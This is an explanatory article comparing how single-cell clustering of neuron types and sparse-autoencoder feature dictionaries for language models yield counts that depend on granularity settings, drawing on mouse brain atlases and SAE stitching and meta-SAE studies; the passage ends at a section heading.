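# How counts of cell types and of sparse-autoencoder features depend on granularity

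## Background on grouping cells and listing features

Biologists want to list the cell types in a tissue, such as the T cells of the blood or the chandelier cells of the brain's cortex. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, want to list a network's features, which are properties it represents internally, such as whether a passage is in Arabic script. Both now get their lists by running an algorithm over a large table of measurements. The length of the list depends on settings that the researcher picks, some of which give a few broad groups and others many narrow ones.

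Granularity is how finely cells are divided into types, or a network's activations into features. A granularity would be privileged if it reflected the structure of the cells or the network, rather than only the method or the user's purpose. Whether any granularity is privileged is an open question in both fields, and the evidence is hard to understand without some idea of how each list is produced.

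### Measuring single cells

An animal's cells carry nearly the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them at a time, copying those into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures these copies for thousands of genes in individual cells. *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* (Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues, 2020) proposed using these measurements as the basis for classifying the cells of the neocortex, the largest part of the mammalian brain. Earlier classifications relied on neurons' shapes, their electrical behaviour or a few marker molecules, and many drew on dozens or at most hundreds of neurons. Experts agreed on what counted as a chandelier cell, but much less on what counted as a basket cell. Early sequencing experiments also covered only a few hundred cells each, but datasets now contain tens of thousands to millions.

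The output is a table with a row for each gene and a column for each cell. *Chapter 6 Clustering*, from the open-source genomics software project Bioconductor, works through a small public example that covers 33,694 genes in 4,147 human blood cells.

### From a table to clusters

*Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (Luecken and Theis, 2019) lists five steps that come before grouping cells: quality control, normalization, data correction, gene selection and dimension reduction. Quality control removes bad measurements. Normalization puts cells on a common scale, since some yield more RNA than others, and data correction removes differences that come from the laboratory. The analyst then keeps the genes that vary most from cell to cell and uses principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the cells differ most. In the blood example, this leaves 25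 numbers per cell.

These steps affect how many groups clustering can find, because a difference that rests on a handful of genes can be lost before the clustering starts. In an example from a Bioconductor chapter, selecting genes afresh within one cluster of 570 cells and clustering again produced five subclusters. These could be real structure that the first pass missed, but the same chapter warns that algorithms will also split a cluster with no distinct subpopulations along quite modest variation.

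The software next builds a graph in which each cell is a node. It finds each cell's nearest neighbours and links two cells if they share any, with a stronger link if they share more neighbours or closer ones. Cells with similar measurements end up densely linked, and a community detection algorithm then searches for these groups, which become the clusters.

A popular algorithm for this is Leiden, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, introduced for networks of any sort. It searches for the division of the nodes that gets the highest score. One of the scores it can use is

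$$H = \sum_c \left[ e_c - \gamma \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2} \right]$$

where $e_c$ is the number of links inside group $c$, $n_c$ is the number of cells in it, and $\gamma$ is the resolution parameter. A group gains one point for every link it contains and loses $\gamma$ points for every pair of cells it contains, linked or not. Merging two groups therefore raises the score exactly when the share of possible links between them that actually exist is greater than $\gamma$. Take two groups of ten cells each, with 20 links out of the 100 possible between them. At $\gamma = 0.1$ they merge, and at $\gamma = 0.3$ they stay apart. Nothing about the cells has changed. Many analyses use a different score, modularity, which compares the links in a group with the number expected by chance, but there too a higher resolution parameter gives more clusters.

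Leiden starts with each cell in its own group and moves cells between groups whenever a move raises the score. It then looks for subgroups inside each group, collapses each subgroup into a single node, and repeats the process on the smaller graph until the score stops improving. The search for subgroups fixes a fault in the older Louvain algorithm. In Louvain, a node that connects two halves of a group can move to another group, leaving the halves with the same label but no link between them. Traag and colleagues found that up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected in this way in their experiments. Leiden guarantees connected groups, but their number still depends on $\gamma$, which the user sets. Leiden also visits nodes in random order and makes some mergers at random, so two runs on the same data may not agree exactly.

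On the 4,147 blood cells, Louvain with default settings returned 11 clusters. Lowering the resolution parameter to 0.1 gave 6. Using a graph with more neighbours per cell instead gave 10, and weighting the links differently gave 12. Leiden with the score above gave 60, six of which had only one cell each. Clusters of 36 and 183 cells appeared in both the 11-cluster and 6-cluster results, but much of the rest merged at the lower resolution, with one cluster reaching 1,746 cells.

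Published studies have to choose specific clustering settings. A 2026 study of breast cancer cells, *Integrating trajectory inference and self-explainable predictive models to explore cell state transitions*, used 50 principal components, 10 neighbours per cell and Leiden at a resolution of 0.3. It chose the resolution using the silhouette width, which measures how much closer a cell lies to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. Bioconductor advises against worrying much about an optimal clustering. It compares clustering to a microscope, where researchers zoom in or out depending on what they want to see, and cautions against treating the number of clusters as an objective truth. Biological interpretation comes after clustering, when the researcher looks at which genes are unusually active in each cluster and decides what kind of cell, if any, the cluster represents.

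### Lumpers and splitters

Naturalists disagreed about how finely to divide species long before biologists could sequence cells. A lumper prefers a few broad groups and a splitter prefers many narrow ones. The *Oxford English Dictionary* credits the words to Charles Darwin's letter to the botanist J. D. Hooker of 1 August 1857, which says, "It is good to have hair-splitters & lumpers." Glenn Branch of the National Center for Science Education collected earlier uses in *Whence Lumpers and Splitters?*. The botanist Hewett Watson wrote of "lumpers & splitters" to Darwin in 1855, and the naturalist Edward Newman paired "hair-splitting" with "lumping" in print in 1845. Branch suspects that the words were in informal use before that.

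In his letter, Watson estimated that Hooker, a lumper, would reduce the number of vascular plant species to sixty thousand or fewer, while the French botanist Alexis Jordan would raise it to three hundred thousand. Darwin later used such disagreements as evidence that species develop gradually out of varieties, since naturalists should then have trouble saying where one species stops and the next begins. The same reasoning applies to cells. Yuste and colleagues report that gene activity shifts gradually across parts of the cortex, and that these gradients fuel arguments between lumpers and splitters over cell types.

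### Sparse autoencoders

A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Each number belongs to one artificial neuron. Interpreting neurons one at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that the network has more features than neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons, and these directions overlap slightly.

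A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler model that tries to recover those directions. It has two parts. For an activation vector $x$, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write them as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{enc}x + b^{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{dec}f(x) + b^{dec}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds an offset, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets many of the results to zero and leaves none negative. This gives $m$ numbers, called activations, one for each latent (an entry in the SAE's dictionary). A latent is active on an input when its activation is above zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of $W^{dec}$ is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its activation and adds the results to get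 an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(f(x))$$

The left part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the approximation. The right part, $S$, penalizes using many latents at once. Bricken and colleagues used the sum of the activations for $S$. Some versions add another term that revives latents which never fire. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The average number of latents active on one input is called the L0, and some SAEs fix this number directly instead of using the penalty.

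Researchers choose the dictionary size $m$ before training. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. The loss has no term for meaning, so people have to read the texts on which a latent fires and work out what it responds to, much as biologists read the active genes of a cluster. An SAE returns latents and a clustering algorithm returns clusters, but it takes separate evidence to show that a latent corresponds to a feature or a cluster to a cell type.

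Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller SAE. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, in an SAE with 512 latents. They found three in an SAE with 4,096 latents. One favoured letters, another favoured digits, and the third favoured strings that encode plain text.

Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires on that token and also supplies the "starts with S" information.

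The general feature in such a pair is the parent and the specific one is the child, and the parent is present whenever the child is. Splitting mostly affects how many entries the list has. Absorption is harder to notice because the entry stays on the list and only its coverage changes. Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to the sparsity penalty, which favours one active latent over two.

### One label or several

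Nobody seems to have published a comparison of cell types with SAE features, so the comparison has to draw on two separate literatures. The two kinds of method are linked mathematically through k-means, a classic clustering algorithm, and this link is much older than SAEs. The user picks a number $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centres among the data. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its items, and repeats these two steps until the centres stop moving.

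The centres form a dictionary. Replace every cell by the centre of its cluster, and the result is a rough reconstruction of the data. In the notation of *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014), this kind of clustering solves

$$\min_{\Phi, X} \|Y - \Phi X\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to } x_n \in \{e_i\}$$

Here $Y$ holds the data, $\Phi$ holds the dictionary, and $x_n$ is the code for item $n$. The constraint requires each code to have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each item is represented by one unscaled dictionary element.

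In *K-SVD*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) describe clustering as an extreme case of sparse representation, because each item is represented by a single element. They built their dictionary-learning algorithm as a generalization of k-means. K-SVD alternates between finding a code for each item and improving the dictionary elements one at a time. If each item may use only one element, with a coefficient of 1, K-SVD reproduces k-means exactly. No two elements then share an item, so each element can be chosen independently, and the best choice is the mean of its items. Without this restriction, several elements can help represent one item, at whatever strengths fit best. An SAE has the same freedom, except that its activations cannot be negative. It also computes its codes with a trained encoder, while K-SVD searches for the best code for each item.

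The equivalence covers k-means but not Leiden, which has no centres and is not designed to reconstruct the data. The two methods share only the rule that each cell gets one label, so a result about reconstruction error in growing dictionaries need not apply to Leiden clusters.

| | Cells | Network |
|---|---|---|
| One item | a cell | the activations at one token |
| What the algorithm returns | clusters | latents |
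| What these may stand for | cell types | features |
| Settings that control granularity | resolution parameter, or $k$ | dictionary size and sparsity |
| Groups per item | one | several (the L0) |

The last row matters most for counting. If a tissue has five types of cell, and any cell may or may not be under stress, a clustering that records both type and stress needs ten clusters. A dictionary needs only six elements, five for the types and one for stress, because a stressed cell can use two of them. Some studies of cells use soft clustering, which gives each cell a probability of belonging to each cluster. These probabilities represent uncertainty about which single label is right, whereas two active latents can mean that two properties are present together.

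When each item gets only one label, something like absorption is unavoidable. If a subgroup splits off into its own cluster, the old cluster keeps only the remaining items, just as the "starts with S" latent kept its words except "short". This is how clustering works, but Chanin and colleagues count it as a failure in an SAE because both latents could have fired.

The settings do not correspond exactly either. Dictionary size resembles $k$, since the researcher fixes both in advance, while the resolution parameter controls the number of clusters only indirectly. Sparsity has no counterpart in ordinary clustering, which assigns each cell to exactly one group, but it affects how finely an SAE divides things. Chanin and colleagues found more splitting in SAEs with a lower L0, so two SAEs with the same number of features can differ in granularity.

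### Four tests of a privileged granularity

A longer list nearly always reconstructs the data better, so a good reconstruction cannot show that a list has the right length. For example, Bioconductor runs k-means on the blood cells with $k = 64$, roughly the square root of the number of cells, only to compress the data before a slow computation. The 64 clusters are not meant to be cell types. Justifying one granularity requires a reason to prefer it to the levels just above and below.

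A score computed from the data alone could single out a number of groups if it peaked there and the peak survived a change of score or algorithm. On the blood cells, the gap statistic, which compares a clustering with clusterings of simulated data, gave 26 clusters for k-means, while Louvain returned 11 by default. Each score also favors some groupings over others. In the experience of Bioconductor's developers, settings that maximize a measure such as the silhouette width separate only the broad cell types, because weakly separated clusters lower the score.

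Another test is whether the same groups reappear in new data. For cells, this can mean resampling the same dataset or, better, sequencing other animals in another laboratory. For features, it can mean training a second SAE or a second network. Bricken and colleagues treat a feature's reappearance in another network as evidence that it is not just an artefact of the method. Testing granularity this way requires comparing several levels of detail, because broad groups may well reappear under almost any procedure. The most informative result would be a level of detail beyond which the groups stop reappearing.

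Groups might also predict properties that were not used to form them. Yuste and colleagues call for checking RNA-based clusters of neurons against the cells' shape, electrical behaviour and connections. SAEs allow a similar check. Their training uses only the activations, so a latent's effect on the network's output can serve as independent evidence. If splitting a group in two does not improve such predictions, the case for the split is weaker, at least for the properties measured.

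The remaining test, a philosophical one, is whether the groups fit an account of kinds that explains why their members belong together. For cells, a shared developmental or evolutionary history is an obvious candidate for that explanation, and Yuste and colleagues favour a hierarchical classification partly because such histories branch. For networks, Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an idealized set of features that an SAE of unlimited size would return, and Leask and colleagues ask whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of indivisible features. An account of kinds could also allow real kinds at several levels at once, as a branching history seems to, and then there would be no single right number to find.

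## Counts of cell types as studies cut more finely

Somatostatin interneurons are cortical neurons that inhibit other neurons and contain a small signalling protein called somatostatin. Neuroscientists recognised several kinds before single-cell sequencing existed. Some send their axons (output fibres) up to the outermost layer of the cortex, others to layer 4, and a sparse group reaches other cortical areas. Agmon and Barth (2024), in *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy*, traced how the number of types found in a decade of sequencing studies rose from three to six, about 20, 45 and then 73.

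### Somatostatin interneurons from 3 types to 73

The three types came from one of the first large studies to sequence RNA in single cells. *Adult mouse cortical cell taxonomy revealed by single cell transcriptomics* (2016) raised the number to six. It covered only the mouse's primary visual cortex and sorted 1,679 cells into 49 types, 23 of them inhibitory.

*Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas* (Tasic, Yao and colleagues, 2018) then reported 133 types, including about 20 somatostatin types. The study used 23,822 cells and added a second area, the anterior lateral motor cortex, far from the visual area. It also switched to a laboratory kit that detected about 9,500 genes in a typical cell, up from 7,800. The second area probably explains little of the rise, because the two areas share nearly all their inhibitory types. The larger sample and better gene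 detection are more likely causes. *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also reported about 20 somatostatin types.

The number of types changed even between versions of the 2018 study. An earlier abstract of *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas*, still in a public data catalogue, reports 116 types in 21,749 cells. The published version has about 10% more cells and 17 more types. Inhibitory types account for most of the increase, rising from 50 to 61. The analysis may have changed as well as the sample.

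More data can also reduce a count. The 2016 study found three clusters of layer 4 neurons in the visual cortex, with many intermediate cells between them. In the 2018 data, the corresponding cells formed a single cluster of 1,404, which the researchers could not split under their own criteria. The cells at its two ends still differed from each other about as much as the cluster differed from one of its neighbours. Tasic and colleagues suggest that wider sampling and better gene detection may have turned three apparent groups into one continuous range.

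The count of somatostatin types next jumped to 45, in *A taxonomy of transcriptomic cell types across the isocortex and hippocampal formation* by Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2021). They sequenced about 1.3 million cells from the whole isocortex (another name for the neocortex), the hippocampus and the regions around it. Fourteen of the 45 types occur only in the hippocampal regions, which leaves 31 for the isocortex.

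This study used two sequencing methods, which allows a rough check on what affects the count. One method gave 1,228,636 cells with about 4,100 genes detected per cell, and the other gave 76,381 cells with about 8,900. Clustered separately, the first set produced 332 groups and the second 324. The counts were close despite the sixteenfold difference in the number of cells, presumably because detecting more genes per cell made up for the smaller sample. Clustering the two sets together gave 388 groups. The Allen Institute's *Mouse Isocortex & Hippocampal Formation Taxonomy*, the public release of this work, lists 379.

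The 73 somatostatin clusters come from a whole-brain atlas, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023). About 4.0 million cells passed its quality checks. Agmon and Barth count 38 of the 73 clusters as belonging wholly or mainly to the isocortex.

| Year | Tissue | Cells in the study | Somatostatin clusters | Of these, in isocortex |
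|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | primary visual cortex | 1,679 | 6 | 6 |
| 2018 | visual and anterior lateral motor cortex | 23,822 | about 20 | about 20 |
| 2021 | all isocortex and hippocampal formation | about 1.3 million | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | whole brain | about 4.0 million | 73 | 38 |

Agmon and Barth describe the growth as exponential, and the total did more than triple between 2018 and 2023, while the isocortex count nearly doubled. The comparison is rough because the 31 types include some that the isocortex shares with the hippocampal regions, but it suggests that about two-thirds of the growth since 2018 came from looking outside the isocortex rather than dividing its cells more finely.

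The number of broader groups has changed much less. In 2021 the researchers added a level called the supertype and sorted the 45 somatostatin clusters into 12 supertypes, ten of them in the isocortex. The 2023 atlas has 12 in the isocortex, including one that it files under a different subclass. Agmon and Barth match nine of the ten older supertypes to one new supertype each, and the tenth to three. They argue that experimenters should stop at this level. The stability is encouraging, but the same institute led both studies, so the second count is not an independent test of the first.

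### The rule that stops the splitting

The whole-brain atlas has four nested levels, with 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. Neurons make up 98% of the clusters. The researchers found the clusters first, then grouped them into the upper levels, partly by hand, so the number of clusters depends most directly on the clustering rule.

The software used Leiden, but a single resolution parameter did not fix the number of clusters. It clustered the cells, then clustered the cells inside each cluster, and went on until no further split passed a test. The test compares two clusters gene by gene. A gene counts towards keeping them apart only if it meets four conditions:

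- Its average activity differs more than twofold between the clusters.
- The adjusted p-value for the difference is below 0.01.
- In the cluster where it is more common, at least 40% of cells use it (50% for cells sequenced with the newer chemistry).
- The share of cells using it in the other cluster is less than 30% of the share in the first.

If 60% of the cells in one cluster use a gene, for example, fewer than 18% may use it in the other. The genes that qualify then contribute to a score,

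$$D = \sum_g \min(20,\; -\log_{10} p_g)$$

where $p_g$ is the adjusted p-value for gene $g$. Two clusters stay separate if $D$ is greater than 150. No gene can contribute more than 20 points, so this takes at least eight genes. Two groups that differ in only seven genes will merge, even if every cell in one group uses all seven and no cell in the other uses any. A cluster must also contain at least four cells, or ten with the older chemistry.

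The threshold of 150 therefore controls how finely the cells are divided, as the resolution parameter does in a simpler analysis. Tasic and colleagues had used the same score in 2018, and they clustered the same somatostatin cells at thresholds of 80, 150 and 300, which require at least five, eight and 16 genes respectively. Lowering the threshold to 80 gave more types, and raising it to 300 gave fewer, with two previously separate types becoming one.

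They kept 150 partly because it can pick up cell states (temporary conditions such as the response to recent light) that a stricter threshold might miss. That is a reasonable choice for an exploratory catalogue, but it means some of the 133 "types" are probably the same kind of cell in different conditions.

The 2023 atlas's total of 5,322 clusters combines results from three different thresholds for how distinct a cluster must be. At the first threshold, the clusters of astrocytes and related support cells missed gradients that were visible when Yao and colleagues mapped gene activity in slices of brain, and some clusters of hindbrain neurons looked too mixed. The researchers clustered these groups again with the threshold lowered to 80, which raised the count for the same 4,041,289 cells from 5,200 clusters to 5,291. They report that the finer clusters matched the brain slices better. They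 then added 31 clusters from a separate set of cell nuclei, for which they had used a threshold of 130.

The rule also helps explain why counts rise as datasets improve. P-values shrink as samples grow, so the same difference between two groups earns more points in a larger dataset. Suppose two groups differ in ten genes. In a small sample, each gene might have a p-value of $10^{-8}$, for a total of 80 points, and the groups would merge. In a larger sample, all ten could reach the cap, and the groups would stay apart with 200 points. A larger sample also makes it easier for a rare group to reach the minimum size. Better gene detection also helps, because a gene that the older method missed in most cells may now reach the 40% or 50% requirement.

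### One dataset at several settings

Studies differ in sample, method and threshold, so the effect of granularity is easier to see when researchers change only the resolution setting. *Allometry of cell types in planarians by single-cell transcriptomics* (Emili, Pérez-Posada and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison, using 28,738 cells from planarians, flatworms that grow when they eat and shrink when they starve. The researchers wanted to know whether large and small worms have the same cell types. They clustered the cells with the Leiden algorithm at resolutions from 1 to 4 and got between about 40 and 73 clusters.

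They chose resolution 3, which gave 64 clusters, based on how well the clusters separated at each setting and whether the clusters agreed with genes that earlier work had linked to known cell types. Using outside knowledge is better than relying on the clustering alone, but it also favours settings that reproduce what biologists already expect.

Even the chosen setting was too fine in some places and too coarse in others. Ten clusters, containing 315 cells in total, had no distinctive genes that the researchers could use to name them. The researchers interpreted these as probable doublets, which occur when the method mistakes two cells for one. The worm's photoreceptors, a known cell type, were grouped with other neurons instead of forming their own cluster. Raising the resolution might separate the photoreceptors, but it could also produce more clusters that nobody can identify. Lowering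 it could merge more known cell types.

The researchers compared large, medium and small worms at all four resolutions, not only the one that gave the 64. Every cluster contained cells from all three sizes, except one cluster of 11 cells at resolution 3 and one of eight at resolution 4. Their main conclusion, that the worms share the same basic cell types, therefore does not depend on which of the four settings is right. It might not hold with much finer clustering, though. At resolution 4 the epidermis split into two clusters, one of which had 125 cells from large worms, 12 from medium worms and one from a small worm. Emili and colleagues treat such differences as cell states, but a splitter could call that cluster a cell type found almost only in large worms.

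Some researchers choose the number of clusters first and adjust the resolution to get it. Ruiz-Amezcua, Nieto Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *A Single-Nucleus Transcriptomic Atlas of the Mouse Lumbar Spinal Cord*, combined 86,378 nuclei from five public datasets. They wanted to compare clusters based on protein-coding genes with clusters based on non-coding genes. A resolution of 0.07 gave 11 clusters for the coding genes. The non-coding genes carry less information per cell, so they raised the resolution to 0.2 to get 11 clusters from those genes too.

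The two sets of 11 clusters were broadly similar, but the coding genes gave five clusters of neurons and two of oligodendrocytes (cells that insulate nerve fibres) and their precursors, while the non-coding genes gave three of each group. The granularity within each kind of cell differed even though the totals matched, so two studies that report the same number of types may not be reporting the same types. The researchers later divided the neurons into 17 subtypes, and the two reference lists they used to label their cells contain 92 and 81 populations.

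### Recounts and comparisons between tissues

The count can also fall when researchers apply a stricter test to each group. *Integrated multimodal cell atlas of Alzheimer's disease* (2024) started from 151 cell types and states that earlier work had found in one part of the human temporal cortex, and kept the 125 that an algorithm could reliably identify again in reference data. Some non-neuronal cells in tissue from 84 donors fitted this list poorly, so the study added 14 groups, for a total of 139. The paper calls these groups supertypes, but the term has a slightly different meaning in the mouse atlas, where supertypes come from merging clusters rather than from pruning a list of fine types.

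The 5,322 mouse clusters may need similar pruning. Yao and colleagues themselves warn that some of the clusters may not be true cell types. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain*, a 2025 comparison of two such atlases, found that many clusters match between the two but that the finest distinctions are hard to resolve.

The counts are not arbitrary, however. In the whole-brain atlas, the number of clusters in a region does not track the number of cells sequenced there. The researchers sequenced far more cells from the cortex and related structures than from the hypothalamus, midbrain or hindbrain, yet those three regions have the most clusters. Their clusters also resemble one another more closely than clusters in the cortex do. The looser threshold for some hindbrain neurons complicates the comparison slightly, but it added fewer than a hundred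 clusters across the whole brain. By this standard, the hypothalamus probably contains a greater variety of cells than the cortex, whatever the correct number of types is for either.

It is harder to identify a privileged granularity from such counts. Under the atlas's rule, the number of clusters should eventually level off as more cells are sequenced, because each gene's points are capped and the requirements for twofold differences and shares of cells do not relax as the sample grows. But a threshold of 80 would produce a higher plateau than a threshold of 150. A stable count would show that the researchers had sampled enough cells for their rule, but they would still need another reason to prefer that rule.

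## What changes when a sparse autoencoder is given a larger dictionary

Loosening the mouse atlas's threshold gave more clusters by splitting existing ones. A larger SAE dictionary splits existing latents too, but it can also pick up features that the smaller dictionary missed, or combine features that the smaller one kept separate. All three make the list of latents longer, so its length alone does not show which has happened.

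Bricken and colleagues were the first to observe this splitting. The base64 latent in their SAE with 512 latents became three at 4,096 and many more at 16,384. They also followed a family of latents for technical writing across the same three SAEs, linking latents that fired on the same tokens at similar strengths. One latent in the smallest SAE fired mostly on "the" in mathematical prose and made generic words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The largest SAE had separate versions for machine learning, abstract algebra and gravitation, which made words such as "dataset", "subgroup" and "spacetime" more likely. Latents merged as well as split between one size and the next, so the links did not form a neat tree.

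Bricken and colleagues thought the right number of latents might matter less than it seems, because a small dictionary could summarize the ideal set of features, if one exists. That works only if the small dictionary covers everything coarsely, and later evidence suggests that it does not.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Latents split again as the SAEs grew, with one San Francisco latent becoming two and then eleven. But the two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no close counterpart in the smallest. Chemical elements that the training text mentioned often nearly always had their own latent, while rare ones often had none, and larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts.

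The researchers found that, as a rough rule, an SAE had about an even chance of containing a latent for a concept when the concept's frequency was close to one divided by the number of latents that ever fired. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an even chance would therefore require a dictionary with about a billion such latents.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tried to separate what a larger dictionary adds from what a smaller one already captures. They wanted to know whether SAEs find canonical units, a complete set of atomic (indivisible) features that no other set could replace equally well.

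Researchers trained eight sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, doubling the dictionary size each time and keeping the sparsity penalty the same.

| Dictionary size | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
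| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The first doubling of the dictionary size cut the error by 18% and the last by 6%. The gains shrank gradually, with no sudden change that would single out one size.

Their method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the effect on the error. It first takes the cosine between each latent's direction in the larger SAE and every direction in the smaller one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If a latent's highest cosine is below 0.7, it counts as novel. Otherwise it is a reconstruction latent, which should carry information that the smaller SAE already has.

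In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the method, Bussmann and Leask compare the two smallest SAEs, which have 768 and 1,536 latents. Of the latents in the larger SAE, 657 were novel and 879 were reconstruction latents. Bussmann and Leask added each of these to the smaller SAE on its own. The error fell for 628 of the novel latents, as expected if they supplied missing information. It rose for 598 of the reconstruction latents, because the SAE was now adding the same information twice.

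One novel latent in the larger SAE fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller SAE respond to words like "suggest", "surely" and "protect", and none has a cosine similarity to it above 0.36. On text where the novel latent fires, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE therefore does not seem to represent "make sure" even coarsely.

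Two SAEs can also differ because training starts from random values, so some apparently novel latents could be due to chance. Leask and colleagues checked this by comparing SAEs of the same size, and 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7. Only 57% of latents had such a match between the two smallest sizes, so chance probably explains a small part of the difference.

The boundary between novel and reconstruction latents is less certain. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and 281 of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. For a second model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues had to use 0.4. Like the score of 150 in the mouse atlas, the threshold affects how many things appear to be new. The existence of novel latents does not depend on the exact threshold, though, because almost every latent well below it improved the smaller SAE.

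Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller SAE instead of being added to them. The researchers link every pair of latents, one from each SAE, whose cosine similarity is above the threshold. In each connected group, they then replace all the latents from the smaller SAE with those from the larger one. This nearly always lowers the L0, because the narrower latents describe the same input with fewer active at once.

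Most swaps raise the error when made alone, but together they must lower it. Adding all 657 novel latents cuts the error by almost 10%, to about 2.5, and making the swaps as well brings it down to 2.22, the error of the complete 1,536-latent SAE. By adding novel latents and then swapping the rest, the researchers could move gradually from one dictionary size to the next.

Bussmann and Leask also built a dictionary by collecting only the novel latents from SAEs of increasing size and then retraining the decoder. With about 40,000 latents, it reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But this method activated far more latents per input (a higher L0). A version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, while the ordinary SAE with 12,288 had an L0 of 44. This suggests that many latents in a large dictionary represent what smaller dictionaries already capture, but with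 fewer latents active at once.

### Latents built from other latents

Some latents in the larger SAEs were close to several latents in the smaller one. Splitting cannot easily explain these, since a split latent should come from only one latent in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues propose that the larger SAEs combine features that the smaller one represents separately.

Suppose a network represents three shapes, each of which can be any of three colours. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can represent the same information with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one.

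The training loss nevertheless favours the nine. Assume that the colour and shape directions, $d_{\text{blue}}$ and $d_{\text{square}}$, have length 1 and lie at right angles, and that the input contains one unit of each. Then

$$d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}} = \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The left side uses two latents, each with an activation of 1, for a sum of 2. The right side uses one latent, whose direction also has length 1, with an activation of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the blue square perfectly, but a penalty on the sum of activations is lower for the single latent. An SAE with only six latents can't give each of the nine combinations its own latent, so it has to represent color and shape separately.

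There can also be many more combinations of features than features. Representing ten colours and ten shapes separately takes 20 latents, while representing every pairing of a colour with a shape takes 100. A dictionary can therefore contain more latents than the network has features, so a large number of latents is poor evidence of a large number of features.

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real SAE by training a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE described the 49,152 directions from one of the GPT-2 SAEs with 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each direction. This accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions.

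Their best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. An earlier blog post by three of the same researchers, who sign as Bart, Michael and Patrick, gives its parts and their strengths:

- science and scientists (0.31)
- prominent figures (0.30)
- astronomical terms (0.25)
- German names, places and words (0.21)
- electricity and energy (0.20)
- words starting with a capital E (0.19)

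A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. To test more than a few appealing examples, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

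Bart and colleagues argue that there was no reason to expect the Einstein latent to be atomic. A network that represents Einstein probably also represents the concepts "scientist", "German" and "famous person". These concepts are always present when Einstein is, so the sparsest solution is a single latent that represents them all. This is close to absorption, where a specific latent activates in place of a general one.

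They also tested whether the parts affect the network's behaviour. When they replaced GPT-2's Tokyo latent with its Paris latent, the network placed Tokyo in France and changed its language and currency. Using a selection of meta-latents, they could make the network favour French and the euro while still placing Tokyo in Japan. The test was informal and covered only a few cities, but it suggests that at least some of the parts influence what the network does.

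The meta-SAE result shows that many latents share components, but not that they consist entirely of those components. The meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained. With only one meta-latent for every 21 latents, it has little capacity for a direction that only the Einstein latent uses, so whatever is unique to that latent would probably end up in the unexplained part. Bart and colleagues do not claim to have found the true atoms. They expect that meta-latents may be no more atomic than the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size, and many of the 2,304 meta-latents do closely match a latent in the SAE with 3,072.

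### Three effects of size, and their counterparts in cells

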